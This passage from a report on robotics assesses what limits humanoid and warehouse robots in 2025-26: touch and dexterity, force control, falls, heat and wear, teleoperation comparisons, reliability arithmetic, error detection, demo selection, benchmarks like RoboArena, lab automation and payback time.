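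Shared methods are a weaker reason to expect agents and robots at the same time than they may appear. Both fields now pretrain large transformers on broad data, and both struggle to test their models and to collect good examples of rare mistakes. GEN-1.5 reportedly learns a task from a few seconds of demonstration, much as language models learn from examples in a prompt. But two groups using the same methods can finish years apart if one of them has to collect its own training data, as Xiaomi did.

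### Whether robots have helped agents

There is little sign so far that progress in robotics has improved software agents. Anthropic's models became some of the best at software work without a concerted effort to improve their skill with robots, so agents evidently did not need much robot data to get this far.

The best evidence for an effect in the other direction comes from Google DeepMind (2026), which reports that ER 1.6 was significantly better than Gemini 3.0 Flash, the general model it came from, in areas such as spatial reasoning. Training aimed at robots can therefore add to a general model's understanding of physical scenes. This result does not show whether such training also makes the model better at writing software or filling in forms. ER 2 can still use a computer after its robot training, so the training did not destroy that ability, but there is no indication from this that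 it helped.

Robot data might help agents with work that has a physical side, such as designing a bracket or checking from video whether a repair has gone wrong. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a general model, one with robot data and one with the same amount of other video, and comparing them on engineering tasks and ordinary office work. If robot data improved only the engineering results, it would be a useful supplement for specialist work. An improvement in office work would be much more surprising, and would give new support to the old idea that handling physical objects helps a machine reason.

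## Whether hands, touch and durability hold robots back

Most robot policies learn to handle objects from camera images and records of movement. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that this data leaves out the most important information, which is what the hand feels. When he published the essay in September 2025, Figure and Tesla had both chosen to train their humanoids mainly on video of people. He thought it would take more than ten years for anyone to profit from a humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

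### What a camera misses

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and reveal an object's shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Separate sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. A camera records none of this, and a hand holding an egg safely can look much like one about to crush it.

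Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

A manipulation researcher who commented on the essay drew a different lesson from the videos, pointing out that the woman had relied on touch all her life but took only about 20 seconds to find a way to do without it. With practice, the researcher suggested, she might have become nearly as quick as before. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and gave the example of reaching into a bag without looking and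 picking out the right object. So touch isn't essential for every manual task, but a robot without it would struggle with some jobs that companies expect humanoids to do.

Brooks also argues from the history of machine learning. Speech recognition, image recognition and language models all learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, used signal processing that the telephone industry had developed to compress a voice and keep it intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back. In an earlier post, *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he wrote that nobody was even collecting rich touch data.

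One reader pointed out that sceptics had made a similar objection to learning language from text alone, and that language models had proved them wrong. The comparison is only partly convincing, because writers describe the world at length, whereas force is visible in a video only through its effects, such as a sponge flattening.

Figure's Helix 2.5 has since tidied toys, made beds and folded towels in unfamiliar homes after learning largely from video. This is more than Brooks's essay would lead readers to expect, but these chores need little touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained why robots can fold towels and T-shirts: the hand only has to open and close, an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter, and the robot can see whether it is holding the cloth. Lighting a match or buttoning a shirt would test Brooks's argument better.

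### Stairs, doors and force

For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (March 2026), a reporter asked two leading roboticists whether their robots could handle any stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, said, "I don't think it's totally solved." Their robots could probably manage a particular staircase or door, but not every one.

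Part of the difficulty is controlling force. Engineers have known for over 40 years how to make a robot arm write on a whiteboard without crushing the pen. They program the arm to behave as if it were on a spring, soft towards the board and stiff along it. This requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task. Learned policies are more general, but they mostly control position rather than force. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently.

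Robots can partly make up for this. In one widely used type of motor, the current is closely proportional to the force, so the motor also works as a force sensor. A robot can also move slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which works if the driver creeps forward. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind said her team was surprised by how much robots could do without any other sensing, though she expects they will need something more for general dexterity. Kuindersma agrees that many useful tasks don't need force control, but doesn't believe a useful autonomous humanoid could rely on position alone.

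A motor in the wrist or elbow can measure how hard the arm is pushing, but it is poor at detecting a coin slipping between two fingertips. Brooks therefore thinks some sensors have to be in the robot's skin. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other substitutes for human touch, he said he had no objection to any of them. He claims that ordinary cameras are not enough, which is much easier to defend than his essay's title.

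### Robot hands in 2026

Researchers have begun to collect the touch data that Brooks found missing. *TouchBridge* (2026) uses touch data to turn demonstrations by human hands into training data for a robot. On four tasks, policies trained on 60 of these demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. A successful teleoperated demonstration took 81.7 seconds to collect, seven times as long as one by hand. If the method works for many more tasks, touch data could become nearly as easy to collect as video, although people would have to wear sensors.

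Other work suggests that robot hands can do delicate tasks without a sense of touch. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a four-fingered and a five-fingered robot hand on tasks such as turning a block within the hand and using a screwdriver. When the hands only copied an operator's finger movements, they nearly always failed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller that determined the contacts needed to move the fingertips and the object where the operator indicated. With this controller, the average success rate was 75%.

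The controller received no touch data. It used the positions of the hand's joints and the object's position and angle, while a motion-capture system tracked what the operator did. This supports the idea that other sensors can replace touch, but homes don't have motion-capture systems, and a camera can't track a key at the bottom of a bag.

Making fingers strong and durable is a separate problem. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers tough and forceful enough for industrial use, and the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s is still the most common robot hand. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the best-documented long studies in homes also used grippers. In one, the robot Dobb-E succeeded 81% of the time over 109 tasks in ten homes.

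### Hooks and grippers

Binder's case for simple grippers relies partly on amputees who farm and weld with a split hook. Research on artificial limbs gives this some support. *The SoftHand Pro platform* reports that users still prefer hooks powered by their own body movements for heavy or dirty work, and that such devices beat their rivals in the Cybathlon, a competition for people using assistive technology. *Upper limb prostheses*, a 2026 review, found no significant difference on standard tests between electric hands with several grips and those with only one. But users of the more complex hands were more satisfied after six months or longer, and the review attributes those hands' disappointing test results partly to slow, awkward controls. More fingers may be of little use until the controller is good enough to use them.

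However, most people with an artificial hand still have one natural hand, which presumably does most of the delicate work. Mind Matters (2022) quotes an account of a study in which nearly 80% of the use of body-powered devices was for pushing, pulling, hanging or steadying things, not grasping them. It would be fairer to compare a robot with two hooks to people who have lost both hands.

Robots don't need to be as capable as people to be worth buying, as Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, points out in Deccan Herald. Much of what Brooks says is compatible with this. A gripper that can pack boxes is useful even if it can't light a match. The survey of robot hands lists "little demand" among the obstacles to robots that can turn objects within one hand. Poor hands are therefore more likely to limit the range of jobs robots can do than to prevent them from being used at all.

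### When a full-size robot falls

Brooks also considers full-size walking robots dangerous and advises people to stay at least three metres away from them. Part of his reason is that a robot's mass grows with the cube of its height if its proportions stay the same. A robot twice as tall therefore weighs eight times as much, and Brooks concludes that it takes eight times the energy to move.

For a fall, even this is too low. The energy released is roughly

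E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is how far its centre of mass drops. Since h also grows by *s*, the energy grows by *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴, or 16 times for a robot twice as tall. Suppose a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.7 metres. The fall releases 35 × 9.8 × 0.7 = 240 joules. A copy 50% larger would weigh 118 kg and release about 1,215 joules, or five times as much.

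Engineers could reduce the danger from a falling robot with lighter materials and padding. But a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only with the square of the robot's height, so a larger robot may need proportionally thicker and heavier legs. The motors also add energy as they try to restore the robot's balance. One reader suggested cutting the power when a fall begins. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast, "like an axe falling on you".

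Many industrial machines stop safely by cutting their power, but a humanoid that loses power collapses. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes tests of an alternative, in which the robot stops moving but keeps its balance. The researchers cut the communication link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stop every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A robot walking at one metre a second could travel up to 1.3 metres in that time. The researchers have not yet calculated how often the complete system would fail dangerously.

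For now, factories can keep people and humanoids apart. In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone apparently from Agility said that regulators already accept this, and called a plan to have robots safe enough to work beside people in 24 months "conservative". Families can't be kept apart from robots in their own homes, so falls are a bigger obstacle there. But falls are mainly a problem for robots with legs. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels, and a low, heavy base would make a robot much less likely to topple.

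### Heat, batteries and repairs

Some measurements support Lee's objection that robots lack endurance. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) describe entering a Unitree G1 in races in Beijing in August. At first, its motors overheated and shut down after about 50 metres, making it fall. The team added plates to carry away heat, limited its speed and trained it to use less force at the hips. It then ran 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds, finishing with its motor electronics at 119°C, 11 degrees below their shutdown temperature. Only seven of the 35 robots entered finished that race.

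Running is unusually demanding, but a walking robot can overheat too. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), a legged robot walked around a factory course with stairs and ramps. With an ordinary control policy, it overheated after 111 minutes. With a policy that took heat into account, it used about a third less energy per lap and kept going for 193 minutes, until the battery was empty. Better software therefore removed what had looked like a hardware limit. At that rate, the robot would still need three batteries to spend an eight-hour shift just walking and climbing.

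Running a larger AI model on the robot would make this worse. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) points out that motors and processors use most of a humanoid's power and that both produce heat. Running the model in a data centre avoids much of the added power use and heat on the robot but brings back the problem of delay.

Arms have less trouble with heat. *RAIPAL* (2026), which describes a humanoid arm, measured how much force each joint could sustain without overheating. For every direction of movement, the limits mostly matched or exceeded human endurance.

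Wear is harder to measure than heat, and good figures on it are scarce. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) gives one of the longer records, from an android that said goodbye to visitors at Expo 2025 in Osaka. Two units ran for a total of 1,131 hours over about six months, roughly the hours one full-time worker would work in that time. Serious breakdowns closed the exhibit for several days at a time, and by the end the batteries had deteriorated until they could barely last a full day. This was light work, and a robot that lifts boxes would probably wear out faster.

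*System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) reports 20 failures of a robot that played tabletop games. Hardware caused 11, and errors of perception or reasoning caused nine. Hardware errors became noticeably more common after about five and a half hours of continuous use. The numbers are small, but they suggest that mechanical faults will account for a growing share of failures as the software improves.

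Repairs can also slow down research. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a thesis, describes breakdowns, scarce spare parts and long repairs as persistent obstacles. Mass production could make spare parts easier to get. The survey of robot hands proposes that a robot assistant in a commercial kitchen should run for hundreds of hours between failures on average. At 300 hours, a robot working 16 hours a day would break down about every 19 days. A restaurant could tolerate that if a technician could swap the broken part in an hour, but not if the robot had to go back to the factory.

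### Separating the body from the brain

Cotra suspects that robots are held back mainly by their brains, while Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Russ Tedrake of MIT agrees with Cotra, telling Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it. Researchers can test this by having a skilled person operate a robot remotely, then letting a policy control the same robot on the same tasks.

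Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, did this with three kinds of two-armed robot and 18 real tasks, including capping a pen, hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. Expert operators succeeded every time. The best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, even though the policies had trained on data for the benchmark. On 42 simulated tasks, the operators succeeded 76% of the time, while the best of 30 policies succeeded 8.8% of the time.

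This is strong evidence that control was the main obstacle on these tasks. It also suggests that such tasks don't require a human sense of touch, because operators usually feel little or nothing through a robot, although they can draw on a lifetime of handling objects.

The perfect score is much weaker evidence of what share of ordinary jobs the robots could do. The operators each had over 1,500 hours of practice and had helped collect the training data. A task that nobody could do through the robots would have produced no successful demonstrations, so the designers would probably have left it out. The results also date from July and don't include newer policies such as π0.7 and Helix 2.5.

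*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared the speed as well as the success of people and four policies using the same arm and two-fingered gripper to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People averaged 10.5 seconds per item and the best two policies about 77 seconds, with failures counted as 240 seconds. The shared gripper can't explain this sevenfold difference. Arkhangelskiy used each policy's default settings, so more careful training might reduce the gap.

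Remote control itself now slows experts down fairly little, at least on some robots. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that an expert using the Astribot system took 28% longer than a person working directly on a simple tabletop task, and 41% longer to open two drawers, put four items in them and close them. According to *In Support of the Hook*, simple tasks took eight to ten times as long with older manipulators for radioactive material as with bare hands.

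An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because the robot's hand may be inadequate or the operator may be unable to feel the object or control so many fingers. Li, Chen and colleagues found that a better controller turned most failures into successes with the same hands, so the operators' early failures had not shown the limits of the hands. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people who shared control of a real robot with a VLA succeeded significantly more often than either the people or the VLA did alone.

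A better experiment would have each operator do every task three ways: with bare hands, with the robot's gripper held like a pair of tongs, and through the robot. If a person could thread a needle with the gripper in hand but not through the robot, the problem would be in the arm, the cameras or the controls. Repeating the robot trials with touch feedback would show how much the lack of touch mattered. The researchers should also choose the tasks from ordinary jobs before anyone has tried them on the robot, and run the robots for months to measure wear.

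## How reliably robots do real tasks

A skilled operator can get a great deal out of today's robots, but a customer who wants to save labour needs to know how often they succeed with nobody at the controls. Rivière and Denain tried to establish this in February for 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, and asked how often it succeeded, how fast it worked and whether it could cope with new objects and places. They then rated the task on their five-level scale:

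1. Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots can do most of the task in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do real work, but only in certain places or conditions.
5. Production deployment: robots do the work commercially, and safely and well enough to be worth the money.

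Two tasks had reached production, two were in pilots and three had been validated in the lab. The other seven ranked below that, including four of the six household tasks. The table covers the main tasks. Its figures come from Rivière and Denain, except those in the last column.

| Task | Level in February | Success | Speed against a person | Transfer | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human | Many products, in places built for the robot | One robot reportedly picks new products without training |
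| Parcel sorting | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | None shown | No change |
| Laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 to 20 times slower | New homes and garments | Helix 2.5 folded towels in unfamiliar homes; no change |
| Tidying | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try | Slow | New homes and objects | Helix 2.5 gives better evidence of transfer; no change |
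| Kitchen cleaning | Significant limits in lab | No robot has done the whole job | 40% slower at loading a dishwasher | New homes, for some parts of the job | No change |
| Cable insertion | Significant limits in lab | 100% for four rigid plugs | 27 seconds a plug | None shown inside a cramped case | No change |
| Furniture assembly | Early research | No robot has done the whole job | Unknown | None shown | No change |
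| Cooking | Early research | Single dishes or steps only | 2.5 times slower at making a sandwich | None shown | π0.7 used an air fryer after coaching; no change |
| Food delivery | Pilot | High, but with no published rate | About 7 km/h on wheels | A few small zones | No change |
| Underwater inspection | Production | Probably well above 99% | No direct comparison | Works in open water | No change |

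Some of these tasks would rank higher if they were narrower. Laundry is still in the laboratory, but folding towels has reached at least the pilot stage. Robots from the company Dyna folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, 99% of them acceptably. Similarly, the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, but that is a much narrower task than wiring the inside of a computer.

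A single figure for all housework doesn't show these differences. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Helix 2.5 did far better at the three chores it had trained on.

### What counts as a success

The rating for warehouse picking depends partly on interviews in which roboticists put reliability above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Amazon's published figures for its Vulcan arms are lower. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* describes a trial in which Vulcan picked requested items from crowded fabric shelves. Between January and March 2025, Vulcan received 6,561 requests. It tried to extract an item 5,157 times and succeeded 4,690 times, or in about 91% of attempts.

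That is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. Most of the difference comes from requests where the software found no safe way to pick the item and passed the job to a person. The first figure is useful to an engineer improving the robot's grasp, but a manager deciding how many people to employ would care about the second. A company that published only the first figure would make its robot look more independent than it is.

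A sister system that puts items into the shelves succeeded in over 85% of 100,000 attempts and averaged 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. These results are more than a year and a half old, and Vulcan has probably improved since. But Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reported in October that only a few thousand of Amazon's million-plus robots were arms that could pick up goods or parcels, and that the company planned to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Vulcan therefore still seems to be more of a pilot than a production system.

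Easier kinds of picking do deserve the higher level. Henry-Fellows's *US autonomous robot passes 50 million boxes unloaded* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, has moved 50 million of them. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a robot from the German company Sereact that picks any product without training and paid for itself in nine months at a Swiss logistics firm. If the nine-month figure is right, it is better evidence than a success rate because the savings had to cover the cost of the robot's failures too, though it comes from only one customer.

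*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in the contest handled about 30 items an hour and failed with 16% of them, while a person could do a harder version of the job at about 400 an hour. Robots have gone from a thirteenth of human speed to nearly matching it in a decade, although Vulcan has specially built tools and does a different job from the contest robot.

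### Why navigation and warehouses are ahead

Navigation is more forgiving than manipulation. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A robot that is only navigating also has few contact forces to manage, so what it learns in simulation is more likely to work in reality. This is why robots can work in places as difficult as the seabed. For example, an underwater vehicle called Hydrus inspects pipes at depths of up to 300 metres, a task that only requires it to film them.

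A robot that is unsure of its route can also usually stop, although stopping can cause other problems. Delivery robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project on Amazon's warehouse floors, where staff could have to close a much larger area to reach one broken-down robot safely. Other robots then had to take longer routes, and workers at the picking stations ran out of work.

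Robots are further along in controlled places than in homes because the owners of those places can remove many difficulties in advance. Amazon's oldest type of mobile robot follows markers on the floor of an area that few people may enter, and lifts shelves built to fit it. Its newer Proteus robots work around people and, since June, have taken instructions in plain language (Dent, 2026, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*), but they still move standard carts. A family that buys new pans, rearranges the furniture or leaves toys on the stairs won't want to retrain its robot each time.

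Warehouse robots also repeat the same job often enough to measure small improvements. Amazon's Robin arm picks parcels out of a pile. In a comparison over about 179,000 picks, a learned method of choosing the next parcel raised its success rate from 95.02% to 96.20%, which cut failures by almost a quarter. A home robot that cleared the table once a day would need about 490 years to make as many attempts. Home robots would have to pool their experience, even though every home is different.

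### What 99% reliability means

A success rate means little without the number of steps in the task. If a task has *n* steps, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance of completing it without an error is

P = *p*ⁿ

If cleaning a kitchen takes 20 steps, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would finish 82% of the time if it succeeded at 99% of steps, and 98% of the time at 99.9%. The 95% robot can therefore look almost perfect in a video of one step but fail to finish the kitchen nearly two times in three.

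The steps in a real task are not independent. If most errors have one cause, such as poor lighting, they will tend to occur together. The robot will then finish the task more often than the formula predicts, but fail repeatedly whenever the lighting is bad.

Warehouse tasks are short, and the difficulty comes from repeating them. A robot that makes 360 picks an hour with 99% reliability fails about once every 17 minutes. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure, one worker can look after about eight robots. At 99.9%, the same worker could look after 83. But at 90.9%, Vulcan's success rate per attempt, a robot working at the same speed would need 66 minutes of help every hour, which is more than one full-time worker could provide.

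Failures per hour can also make a slow robot look good. A robot that makes only 36 picks an hour and fails at a tenth of them also has 3.6 failures an hour. Arkhangelskiy found in real data that different reasonable ways of combining speed and reliability ranked different policies first. A buyer has to know the speed, the failure rate, and how much work each failure causes.

### Detecting and correcting errors

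A robot can be useful with a modest success rate if it notices its failures before they do any harm. *Stow* (2025), Amazon's paper on its shelf-filling system, gives an example. The robot pushes the contents of a compartment aside with a thin metal plate and measures how much room it has made. If the gap is narrower than the new item, the robot doesn't try to insert it. While the item is going in, the robot checks how far apart its gripper's fingers are. If they are still as far apart as the item is wide, the item hasn't left the gripper, so the robot pulls it back and returns it to the queue for another try.

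A failure of this kind wastes only time. A simple insertion takes 10.9 seconds on average, and one that requires pushing things aside takes 13.7. Dropping or crushing an item is worse, because a person has to clear it up.

The effect on a long task is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the share of errors that the robot detects while it can still correct them, and *r* the chance that its correction works. The success rate per step then rises from *p* to

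*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

For example, with *p* = 0.95, *d* = 0.9 and a second try as likely to work as the first (*r* = 0.95), *q* is 0.99275. The robot would complete all 20 steps 86% of the time instead of 36%. The table shows other cases, again with *r* equal to *p*.

| Success per step | No correction | Detects half its errors | Detects 90% of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 86% |
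| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

A robot that is 95% reliable but catches most of its errors does better than one that is 99% reliable but catches none. In the warehouse example, detecting 90% of errors and trying again would reduce failures from 3.6 an hour to about 0.4, or one every two and a half hours.

These figures are optimistic, because whatever caused the first failure may also spoil the second try. If corrections worked only half the time, the 86% would fall to 57%. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports such repeated failures in a robot that moved bags from a bin into boxes. Its most common errors included picking up several bags at once and pushing a bag only partly into the box, and in some cases it tried to recover and still failed. The bag was removed at the end of each one-minute attempt,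 whether or not the robot had packed it. On a working production line, a half-packed bag would stay there until somebody dealt with it.

Detecting an error can be harder than avoiding one. BTW Media cites a test on Amazon's public picking data in which a basic detector found only 34% of the cases where a robot had picked up more than one item, and raised false alarms on 5% of the good picks. For a robot making 360 picks an hour at 99% reliability, that would mean about 18 false alarms an hour, five times the number of real failures. Better detectors surely exist now, but adjusting any detector to miss fewer errors also makes it raise more false alarms.

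A robot can't undo some errors, such as overcooking pasta, and this is one reason cooking ranks so low in Rivière and Denain's assessment. Folding towels might be a good first task for a home robot, because it can refold a towel after a mistake.

### How companies choose what to show

Most public evidence about robots comes from the companies that make them, and they choose the task, the room, the objects and which take to show. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips of robots that have trained for one task in one setting. Some videos are sped up by varying amounts, which makes the robot's real speed hard to judge. In one clip from Physical Intelligence, a robot orients its key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that lock.

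The key was part of a set of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson designed to be too hard for current methods. They included spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange. According to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*, Holson expected some of them to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence claimed them all within three months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson told Scientific American that each task took hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations.

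This was a real advance, and it counts against the view that such tasks require a sense of touch. But the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. At that rate, a robot has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so almost any company could film a successful attempt in an afternoon.

Long, uncut recordings are much better evidence than edited clips because companies can't edit out the failures, though they still choose the task. Figure's parcel-sorting video lasted an hour. Dyna's robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help.

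Product announcements can mislead in a similar way, because a count of them includes systems that were later dropped. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several robot arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the page saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would use the underlying technology elsewhere.

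### What independent tests add

Academic tests avoid some of these problems but are often too small. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers on robot policies and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave a confidence interval. A robot with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that a robot is at least 99.9% reliable, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Few laboratories can run that many, but a busy warehouse robot makes 3,000 picks in a day.

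Small changes to the set-up can also affect results. In Arkhangelskiy's own tests, changing which side the camera and the bin were on shifted one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best policies. Policies can also score well on fixed tests by memorising them. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks to 0% once the objects were slightly out of place.

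RoboArena tries to solve this by letting many people set the tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe how it works. Evaluators at seven institutions use the same type of robot arm. For each comparison:

1. A central server assigns the evaluator two policies without revealing which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. Both policies attempt the task from nearly the same starting position.
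4. The evaluator scores the progress each one made and says which was better.

Developers can't prepare for the exact task, and evaluators can't favour a policy they recognise by name. To check the method, Atreya and colleagues also ran every policy on every task, 4,284 trials in all. The paired comparisons produced rankings closer to the results of these trials than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

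But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough to use. In June, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that Spirit v1.6 led RoboArena with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia policy with 1,881. On the chess rating scale usually used for such scores, a 43-point lead means that Spirit's policy would win about 56% of direct comparisons, though it could win many of them by failing less badly than the Nvidia policy.

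The lead was also uncertain. The itcanthink blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that Spirit's score rested on relatively few comparisons, and that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often failed to complete the comparisons they were assigned. Atreya and colleagues had warned that they had not tested their system against dishonest evaluators. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) confirmed that the organisers had found some evidence of manipulation and taken steps to protect the results.

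RoboArena's tasks are mostly picking things up and putting them down with one arm, so it provides little evidence about cooking or furniture. NVIDIA says that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, as on RoboArena. This suggests that developers can use a simulator to choose between policies, even if they can't trust it to predict how often a robot will succeed.

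In other outside tests, real robots had low success rates. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 12.7% of the time on 11 tasks from the public test RoboChallenge, while the paper's own model succeeded 33.6% of the time. π0.5 had a similar success rate, 12.8%, in RoboDojo, which used different tasks and robots. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, had shown it tidying unfamiliar homes. The outside tests included harder tasks, such as inserting objects, and other laboratories may not have trained the model as well as its developer could. But two such similar results make it unlikely that either was a fluke.

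The StarVLA model's average progress score was 54.5 out of 100, much higher than its success rate. It often completed a good part of a task but failed to finish, which would fit with errors building up over many steps.

### Robots in the laboratory

Scientific laboratories are among the places where unreliable robots most directly hold AI back. An AI system can read the literature in an afternoon and propose new molecules, but somebody still has to make and test them. Suppose a project takes three weeks of reading and design followed by seven weeks of experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project still takes 7.3 weeks instead of ten. To save much more time, AI would have to choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them, or robots would have to do them faster.

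Machines have done some laboratory work for decades. Nautilus describes the AutoAnalyzer of 1957, which let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour, and the machines that drug companies were using by the 1990s to screen hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. But these machines repeat a fixed sequence, while research often requires a new procedure every week. A stuck cap or misplaced tube can also stop the machines. Only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use have automated versions.

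Michelle Lee, who runs Medra AI, thinks it would be a mistake to automate the instruments one by one. An automated centrifuge costs $80,000, while an ordinary one costs $2,000. Medra instead uses general-purpose robot arms, of the kind found in car factories, to operate ordinary equipment. Scientists would correct the robot as they would a new assistant, for instance by telling it to put the pipette in deeper.

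This is a sensible compromise, since a laboratory is more orderly than a home and has trained people nearby. But the work can be delicate. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard, has operated on the brains of hundreds of mice. Fitting an anaesthetised mouse into the frame that holds its head can take a beginner half an hour, and an error of a few millimetres ruins the experiment. Every skull is slightly different, and Chahyadinata finds it hard to explain how to choose the right spot.

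Lee told Nautilus that Medra would switch to humanoids in three years, though she expects full human dexterity to take five to ten. Ken Goldberg called the plan "science fiction" because nobody knows how to reproduce human dexterity. Nathan Lepora of the University of Bristol thinks a humanoid body doesn't matter, because an arm hanging from the ceiling would work just as well if it had a good enough hand.

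Lee and Goldberg disagree less than it seems, because Medra plans to start with easier work. Moving tubes between machines or pipetting into standard plates is more like warehouse picking than surgery.

Even there, a laboratory robot has to notice its own mistakes reliably. A dropped tube is obvious, but a tube with slightly too little liquid looks normal and produces a wrong result, which might mislead both the scientists and the AI that planned the experiment. A robot could guard against this by weighing each tube and recording every movement, which few people would have the patience to do. Irregular work such as surgery will probably depend on human hands for longer, and AI could speed it up mainly by advising the people who do it.

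## How fast robots can be built and put to work

If a company released software tomorrow that could control a robot as well as a person controls their own body, most of the robots needed to use it would not exist yet. How eagerly companies built them would depend largely on how soon a robot paid for itself.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

In Binder's optimistic example, a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock. The price is plausible because a humanoid uses the same kinds of parts as a car, and the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note gives a higher range for today's humanoids, $30,000 to $150,000.

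The example also assumes that the robot is as fast as a person, never stops and costs nothing to run. Without those assumptions, the payback time in weeks is

W = C / (H × (*vw* − *m*))

where C is the robot's price, H is how many hours it runs each week, *v* is its speed compared with a person's, *w* is the hourly wage it saves and *m* is its running cost per hour.

If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, which is within the usual range for today's robots, it replaces $7.50 of labour an hour and pays for itself in 24 weeks. If it also runs only half the time, because of charging, breakdowns or a lack of work at night, that takes 48 weeks.

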